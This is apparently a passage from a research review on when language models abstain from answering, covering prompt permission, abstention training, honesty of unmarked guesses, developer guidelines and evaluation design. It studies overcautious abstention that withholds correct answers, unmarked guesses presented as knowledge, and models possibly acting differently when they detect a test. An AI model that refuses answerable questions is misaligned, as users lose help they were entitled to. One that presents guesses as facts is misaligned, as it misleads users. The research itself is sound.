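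A model trained without the sentence still reacted to it. It abstained on 44% to 88% of questions when the sentence appeared in the test prompt, compared with 22% to 48% for the original model.

The 9 points may overstate how much the model abstains without permission. Even before training, it abstained on up to 44% of questions without the sentence about abstaining, which is high enough to suggest that the rest of the prompt already allowed it to express doubt.

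Longer answers provide better evidence of carry-over. Huang and colleagues asked for biographies with as many specific details as possible and left out the sentence about confidence. The trained model still declined 12.6% of these requests, while the original declined none. In the biographies the trained model did write, 42.0% of the facts were correct, compared with 35.4% for the original. But the trained model declined less than 1% of requests in two other sets that called for long answers.

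### Training OLMo 3 to follow a threshold

Moon's training experiment shows that learned abstention can depend closely on the prompt's wording. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Each of 2,276 trivia questions appeared with four prompts: one with no scoring rule, one with an instruction never to abstain, and two with scoring rules that set thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The target was always an answer for the first two prompts. For the threshold prompts, the target was an answer only if the model's estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

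Moon trained the model to abstain only when a rule allowed it. When tested, this behavior extended poorly to thresholds that had not appeared in training. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. It answered 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75.

Moon then put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question and kept the rule with its 0.75 threshold. Coverage rose from 1% to 93–94%, even though "I don't know" is short enough to satisfy the new instruction. The same sentence had reduced abstention in models without this training, but by far less. This is probably because the model had learned to abstain on prompts that looked like those in training, and the added sentence made this prompt look different.

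Training did not increase abstention under another form of permission either. When the prompt said to answer "I don't know" if the model did not know, the trained OLMo abstained slightly less than the original. When the prompt did not mention abstaining, its abstention rate fell by 6.6 points, as expected, because training had always required an answer to such prompts.

A control version of OLMo, trained on labels from a different model, was about as good at choosing which questions to answer. Moon concludes that OLMo had learned which questions tend to be difficult, not which ones it would get wrong itself.

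Training with four thresholds instead of two partly fixed the first problem. In a single run, coverage correctly fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But asking for a few words still raised coverage to 93%.

The original method worked better on Qwen2.5 7B. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. The trained model averaged 0.088 points per question at this threshold, up from −0.054 before training, while always abstaining would have scored 0. Labels based on Qwen's own errors also worked better than labels from another model, so it seems to have learned something about what it knew. Qwen may have done better partly because 29% of its training examples at the 0.9 threshold called for an answer, compared with 3.3% of OLMo's. OLMo may simply have learned to always abstain at high thresholds.

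The Qwen result comes from one training run and 500 questions, and the OLMo result from one training method on a small model, so other training may do better. Moon reports that Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, and that these models beat a threshold applied from outside when penalties were high. A single model that received the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. A fixed default may therefore be easier to train than a threshold that users can change.

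Developers can also leave the decision to a program outside the model. Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer correctly, gave them prompts that did not mention abstaining, and withheld the answers that a separate classifier rated least reliable. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the error rate among the remaining answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although TruthRL did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. This system can abstain without the user asking it to, and changing the prompt cannot turn the check off. However, the classifier must be trained on questions with known answers, and it may work less well on other kinds of question.

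### Whether an unmarked guess is dishonest

Whether a model should abstain without being asked to depends partly on whether its answers are sincere assertions, which present something as the speaker's real belief. A student who guesses a date in an exam with no penalty for errors isn't lying, because the examiner asked for an answer, expects some guesses and already has the correct dates. On this view, honesty applies to sincere assertions, and an exam answer doesn't have to be one. Neither does a model's answer when the model is told to reply with a single letter or never to abstain.

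A defender of this view could accept a model that abstains only when invited, because it gives its best guess when the task calls for one and admits ignorance when the prompt shows that the user would prefer that. Guessing is also useful because some guesses are right, as some of GPT-5-mini's were on SimpleQA.

The argument is much weaker for an ordinary question. Someone who asks for a person's birthday usually doesn't know it, so they can't tell a guess from a fact. They also haven't agreed to exam rules, and may act on the date they receive. If they never mention abstaining, the model's default is their only protection against an unmarked guess. Chat services warn users that replies may contain mistakes, but the warning is the same for every reply, so it doesn't show which answers to check.

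A model is not always justified in guessing just because a prompt requires a particular format. Kalai and colleagues' birthday prompt required a date but included the condition "If you know", so a model that replied with a date implied that it knew.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the model can say that it is guessing. A user who reads "I'm not sure, but it may be in March" gets an answer and knows how far to trust it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about formats that leave no room for such a caveat, where the exam argument is also strongest.

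The abstention training described above does little to encourage marked guesses. Zhang and colleagues' grader, which also set the rewards, counted a wrong answer as wrong even if the model expressed doubt. A model therefore gained nothing by marking a guess. Wei and colleagues describe an alternative called RLCR, in which the model always answers but also states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

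1 − (*c* − 1)² if the answer is right, and −*c*² if it is wrong

A model with probability *p* of being right gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of *c* = *p*, so it has an incentive to report its confidence honestly. Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will give wrong answers if it always answers. Those wrong answers matter less to a user who sees that the stated confidence is only 20% than to one who copies the answer into a form without it.

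### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec, OpenAI's guidance for its models, ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. It calls for models to express uncertainty when that would affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences. It does not make either conditional on the user's permission.

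The ranking does not set a confidence threshold for answering. It fits any reward for abstaining that falls between the rewards for wrong and right answers. All three rewards that Wei and colleagues tried meet this condition, although they imply thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. A binary reward does not fit, because it treats abstaining as equally bad as a wrong answer. No single threshold fully reflects the advice about consequences, since a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose would call for different amounts of caution.

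Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the models should be calibrated and open about how confident they are. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so arguing a side at the user's request or answering within a framework that is clear from the context does not count as lying. An exam could be such a framework, so the constitution could allow a guess when the format clearly requires one, but this exception does not cover an ordinary factual question.

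Both documents therefore support expressing doubt by default, but neither requires a model to withhold every uncertain answer. Anthropic's constitution also warns that excessive caution does real harm. In *ConfQA*, training cut the share of SimpleQA questions answered correctly from 16.8% to 4.9% under a prompt to answer only when confident. At a threshold of 0.75, Moon's trained OLMo withheld about 95% of the correct answers it should have given. Users in such cases have to look elsewhere for answers the model could have given them.

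Without a search tool, an unnecessary abstention leaves the user with no answer, but if the system can search after abstaining, the user usually just waits a little longer. Huang and colleagues used their model's "I am unsure" as a signal to search the web. On SimpleQA, the system answered 77.2% of questions correctly, compared with 78.1% when it searched every time. On CRAG, searching only when needed cut the typical waiting time from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds without reducing accuracy.

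## Which abstention rate an evaluation should report

Huang and colleagues trained a Llama model to admit when it was unsure. It abstained far more often when the prompt included their sentence about confidence. The rates with and without the sentence are both correct, so anyone who wants to publish a single abstention rate for the model has to choose which prompt to base it on.

### The case for each rate

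The abstention rate without explicit permission describes what most users get. Few people tell a model what to do when it is unsure, so most don't benefit from what it could do with a better prompt. Those who most need protection from invented answers may not know that models invent them.

However, a model's abstention rate without permission varies with the prompt. Pramono and colleagues found that, on videos that stop before the outcome, asking for the reasoning and the answer in separate fields raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention from 43% to 67% but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 17% to 8%. An evaluation of unasked abstention therefore needs several prompts that don't give permission to abstain. For a finished product, it should also include the standing instructions the product gives the model.

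The argument for reporting the best result that any prompt can produce is that it shows what the model can do and what a company can get when it builds a product on the model. The company only has to give permission to abstain once, in the system prompt, and every user then benefits. A test without that permission could lead the company to reject a model that would suit it well.

The best prompt is the one that makes a model abstain most selectively, not most often, because a prompt can make some models abstain on almost everything. Finding it takes some searching. An evaluator who tried only plain permission on Llama 3 8B would have concluded that the model could not abstain selectively, but it did with Zong and colleagues' I-CALM prompt.

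The prompt that a search finds best on one set of questions may do badly on another. Moon chose the best of three policies for each of twelve small models on common trivia questions, then applied it to questions about more obscure subjects. The policies were a scoring rule with a 50% threshold, the same rule plus the "I abstain" line, and always abstaining. For ten models, the rule alone did best on the common questions. On the obscure ones, the chosen policies scored on average 0.062 points per question below always abstaining, while the rule with the line scored 0.013 above it. Evaluators should therefore choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its results on another.

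A third answer is to report both rates and the elicitation gap between them. Neither rate predicts the other, and the gap helps show what needs fixing. If a model abstains well only with permission, a sentence in the system prompt may be enough. If it does badly either way, it may not recognise which questions it can't answer.

### How the choice changes a ranking

TRAPSBench shows how much depends on this choice. Pramono and colleagues rank models by a score that combines correct answers with selective abstention:

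score = accuracy × max(0, *J*)

Accuracy here is the share of answerable items that the model gets right, and the formula replaces a negative *J* with 0.

On videos in which a wall hides the outcome, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 18.8% of the unanswerable items without permission. It also abstained on 3.0% of the answerable items and got 80.0% of them right, so

score = 0.800 × (0.188 − 0.030) ≈ 0.13

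With permission, the three figures were 84.3%, 6.6% and 81.0%, so

score = 0.810 × (0.843 − 0.066) ≈ 0.63

Accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all of the fivefold increase came from better abstention.

A model's overall score is the average of its scores on four groups of items. The table shows the results for six of the sixteen models.

| Model | Score without permission | Rank | Score with permission | Rank |
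|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.292 | 1 | 0.467 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 0.246 | 2 | 0.441 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.199 | 4 (tied) | 0.564 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.160 | 8 | 0.215 | 14 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.126 | 11 | 0.447 | 5 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.064 | 14 | 0.400 | 9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash under both prompts. Without permission, it still ranked lower because it abstained on far fewer unanswerable items. With permission, it abstained on slightly more of them than Flash, so it ranked higher. The prompt with separate fields left Flash ahead, 0.328 to 0.178. On these results, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better choice for a company that plans to include permission in its system prompt, and Flash is better for someone who will use the plain prompt.

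A model that answers every answerable item correctly but never abstains gets a combined score of 0, the same as a model that always abstains. On the videos that stop too early, GPT-5 Mini scored 0 under the plain prompt, although it got 56% of the answerable versions right. An evaluation should therefore report accuracy and *J* separately as well as the combined score.

The gap alone can also be misleading. On faulty questions about unpredictable scenes, permission raised Qwen3-VL Instruct's score by 0.026, from 0.490 to 0.516. On videos that stop too early, it raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score by the same amount, from 0.008 to 0.034. Qwen already abstained on most of the faulty questions without permission, so it had little room to improve. Flash-Lite abstained on only 6% of the incomplete videos even with permission. The gap can also be negative, as it was for Claude Opus 4.7 when Liu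 and colleagues required it to check every task first.

It is best to report the abstention rates with and without permission, and the gap between them, so that readers can find the rate that matches their own use. If there is room for only one rate, the choice should depend on who writes the prompt. The rate without permission suits a chat assistant that the public uses directly, and the rate with permission suits a model that companies will build into products with their own instructions.

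### Which replies count as abstentions

Both rates depend on how graders classify replies. Moon compared two methods. A language model judged whether each reply attempted an answer, and a program searched each reply's first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know", "abstain" or "not sure".

The two methods gave quite different results when the prompt contained only the scoring rule with a 75% threshold. Both methods counted 12.7% of replies as abstentions. The language model counted a further 7.7% that did not declare an abstention in the first sentence. Another 1.6% opened with one of the phrases but, according to the language model, went on to give an answer.

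The differences were greatest in models that rarely declared their abstentions. In the final version of Tulu 3, 5.1% of replies were undeclared abstentions and only 0.1% were declared, so the phrase search would find almost no abstentions. The final version of OLMo 3 declared most of its abstentions (55.9% of replies), but another 14.3% of its replies were undeclared abstentions.

When the prompt also told models to reply with an answer or "I abstain", the two methods disagreed on only 0.4% of replies. A phrase search therefore misses abstentions mainly when the prompt doesn't supply the wording, so it overstates the effect of permission. By the phrase search, the added line raised abstention from about 14% to 91%, but the starting rate was really about 20%. The error could be larger with a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining, because it suggests no wording.

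The grading method also changed one of Moon's findings. Moon tested whether models answered more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. On average, they answered 6 percentage points more often with the language model as grader and 3 points less often with the simple program, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of models.

The language model matched hand labels more often than the program did. Moon labelled 240 randomly chosen replies without knowing which model or grader they came from, and settled disagreements with a second rater, an instance of Claude. The language model matched the final labels on 97% of these replies and the program on 84%. On another 60 replies, chosen because the two methods disagreed, the language model matched 87% of the labels and the program 10%.

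Unfinished replies can also inflate the abstention count. Moon gave OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model, 100 questions without any scoring rule and counted 21 abstentions. In 18 of them, the model reached the length limit before it finished reasoning and had not declined to answer, so it would be misleading to report that it abstained unasked on 21% of the questions.

Some kinds of reply are hard to classify, even for good graders. The three judges in TRAPSBench all agreed on 99.5% of replies about videos that stop too early to answer the question, but on only 88.3% of replies to faulty questions about the same scenes. A reply that points out the fault and then describes the video might count as either an answer or an abstention.

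Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by sorting replies into more than two groups: answers, hedged guesses, abstentions, corrections of a faulty question, and unfinished replies. They can then calculate the abstention rate twice, counting hedged guesses first as abstentions and then as answers, and should tell readers if the main finding changes. People should also check a sample of replies from every prompt, since a grader that works well on "I abstain" may be less accurate on a long, vague reply.

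### A test that separates the three explanations

Comparing one prompt that permits abstention with one that doesn't cannot separate the three explanations for why permission raises abstention. A better test would ask each model the same questions in new conversations under six kinds of prompt. About half of the questions would have answers, ideally including some the model gets right and some it gets wrong, and the rest would be unanswerable versions of them. At least two of the models should share a pretrained model but differ in their later training.

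- **No mention:** the question alone.
- **Permission:** the question and "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'".
- **Placebo option:** the question and "Reply with your answer or with 'Cerulean'", with no explanation of the word.
- **Brevity:** the question and "Keep your reply to a few words".
- **Stated threshold:** a scoring rule that makes abstaining worthwhile below 10%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 90% confidence.
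- **Forced answer:** the question and an instruction never to abstain.

The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Prompt | Permission releases a judgement | Permission produces the abstention | Training sets the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | Little abstention, though the model can tell the questions apart | Almost no abstention | Rates differ between models with different training |
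| Permission | Abstention rises mainly on unanswerable questions and would-be wrong answers | Abstention rises about equally on all questions | The effect depends on the starting rate, and cautious models may get worse |
| Placebo option | Little use, unless the model takes the word to mean "I don't know" | About as much use as real permission | Use differs between models |
| Brevity | Little change | Little change | Possible change if training tied abstention to a particular form of prompt |
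| Stated threshold | Abstention rises steadily with the threshold | Abstention jumps when the rule appears, then stays flat | Models follow the threshold only if their training taught them to |
| Forced answer | Most withheld answers prove wrong | Withheld answers are right about as often as the others | The share of right answers withheld differs between models |

The results are unlikely to match one column exactly, but Liu and colleagues' two measures would help show how much each explanation contributes. If permission mainly lets a model act on a judgement it already makes, the model should separate the two kinds of question before it gets permission (*d′* above 0), and permission should mostly lower the amount of doubt it needs before abstaining (*c*). If permission produces the abstention by itself, *d′* should stay near 0. If training sets the default, *c* should differ between models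 before any prompt mentions abstaining.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, models often chose the placebo, a random word offered in place of "Unknown". One model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". To distinguish this use from a general attraction to extra options, researchers should check which questions models answer with the word. If models choose "Cerulean" on the same questions as "I don't know", and with a similar *J*, the word is serving as permission to abstain. If its *J* is near 0, the option probably attracts them regardless of the question.

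An evaluation should test a request for brevity in a separate prompt, because some prompts that permit abstention also restrict the length of the reply. In Moon's experiment, adding a request to answer in a few words to the 75% rule lowered abstention from 20% to 9%, so brevity probably does not explain why permission raises abstention. Researchers should also add the brevity request to the permission prompt to check whether the two interact. The two did interact in the OLMo model that Moon had trained to follow thresholds, which almost stopped abstaining when the request was added.

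The thresholds should include low values. At 10%, a model should withhold only answers that are very unlikely to be right. If it abstains about as often at 10% as at 90%, it is probably reacting to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold. Testing several thresholds also reveals cases where the model abstains on a question at one threshold but answers it at a stricter one.

Researchers can collect forced answers in two ways. Zong and colleagues ask for a best guess only after the model has abstained, while Moon also asks the model every question with an instruction never to abstain. Moon's method is more useful for comparing prompts, because they can all be evaluated using the same set of right and wrong answers. But forced answers can differ from those a model would otherwise give, so researchers should report how often the instruction changes the model's answers.

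Such a test is feasible. A model would answer each question 13 times, with three wordings of the permission sentence, two placebo words, five thresholds, and one version each of the plain, brevity and forced prompts. For 500 questions, that makes 6,500 replies per model. Pramono and colleagues collected more than 387,000 replies from sixteen models, or about 24,000 per model.

### What to report

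For each prompt, an evaluation should report coverage, accuracy on answered questions and *J*. It should also report the two shares used to calculate *J*, which are the share of would-be wrong answers the model withheld and the share of would-be right answers it withheld. Users can then weigh these shares according to whether they care more about avoiding errors or getting answers.

*J* is easier to interpret beside a simple alternative with the same coverage, because the comparison shows whether it is worth letting the model decide when to abstain. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to state its confidence in every answer, then kept only the most confident answers. At 56% coverage, this produced a *J* of 0.48, slightly better than the 0.44 from the model's own abstentions under I-CALM. For Llama 3 8B, the model's own abstentions were much better, with a *J* of 0.49 compared with 0.28 for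 selecting answers by confidence.

An evaluation should report both how much abstention changes as the threshold rises and the share of questions with reversals. A confidence interval helps distinguish a flat response from an imprecise measurement. Moon found that raising the threshold in prompts with the "I abstain" line slightly reduced abstention, with a 95% interval for the fall of 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. This interval rules out even a small average increase for these models and questions.

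The elicitation gap also needs an interval, and asking the same questions under both prompts makes it much narrower. Suppose a model abstains on 100 of 500 questions without permission and on 125 with it, a gap of 5 percentage points. If *u* questions switch to abstention and *v* switch away from it, the standard error of the gap for *n* questions is

√(*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²/*n*) / *n*

With 30 switches to abstention and 5 away from it, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 7.3. If the researchers had used a different set of 500 questions for each prompt, as in a split-ballot survey, the interval would run from about −0.2 to 10.2, and they could not be confident that permission had any effect.

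Resampling works for gaps in *J* and in the TRAPSBench score, which have no equally simple formula. Researchers draw questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep each question's replies under all the prompts together. They recalculate the gap, repeat the process about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results. Matched answerable and unanswerable items should stay together too.

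Repeating the test on the same questions doesn't show how much the abstention rate would vary with different questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had permission to abstain, its abstention rate on the unanswerable videos with walls varied by only about one percentage point across Pramono and colleagues' three runs. But there were only 202 such videos, so a different sample could easily have given a rate about 5 points higher or lower.

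Resampling questions doesn't account for wording either. In Moon's experiment, the difference between two paraphrases of the same rule was far larger than the sampling error. An evaluation should therefore use several wordings and report the range of results. It should also run the prompts with and without permission at the same time, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and the effect of an update between the two runs could be mistaken for an effect of permission.

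### Whether permission reveals the test

One objection to measuring abstention with permission is that the permission may show the model that it is being tested. The sentence Pramono and colleagues use to give permission begins "If a question is unanswerable", which suggests that some of the questions are. The model might then check for trick questions more than it would with an ordinary user, and the result would overstate how well it recognises missing information.

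But a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining also gives the model a cue. A multiple-choice question implies that one option is right, and the robot waiting for a "final answer" in Pramono and colleagues' plain prompt implies that the model should give one. No prompt is completely neutral, so the rate without permission may understate what the model recognises, and the rate with permission may overstate it.

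The cue also matters less if it will be present in real use. If a company puts the same sentence in its system prompt, the test still gives some indication of how its product will behave. The result is less useful if the model is reacting to the style of the test questions, since the company's customers will write differently. This problem affects both abstention rates.

TRAPSBench provides some evidence against the idea that permission only makes models suspicious. General suspicion should raise abstention on answerable videos too, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro that rate rose only slightly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the internal difference between answerable and unanswerable items pointed in nearly the same direction with and without permission (a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means identical direction). Neither result rules out that idea, because a model that suspected a trick might examine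 the video more carefully.

Researchers could test this directly by varying what the permission implies about how many questions are unanswerable. They could tell the model in one version that nearly every question has an answer but that "I don't know" is acceptable, and in another that many questions have no answer. They could also place the same questions inside ordinary requests, such as an email asking for help with a report. If the model still often abstains on unanswerable questions when it is told they are rare and the request looks ordinary, it probably isn't abstaining because it expects a trick.
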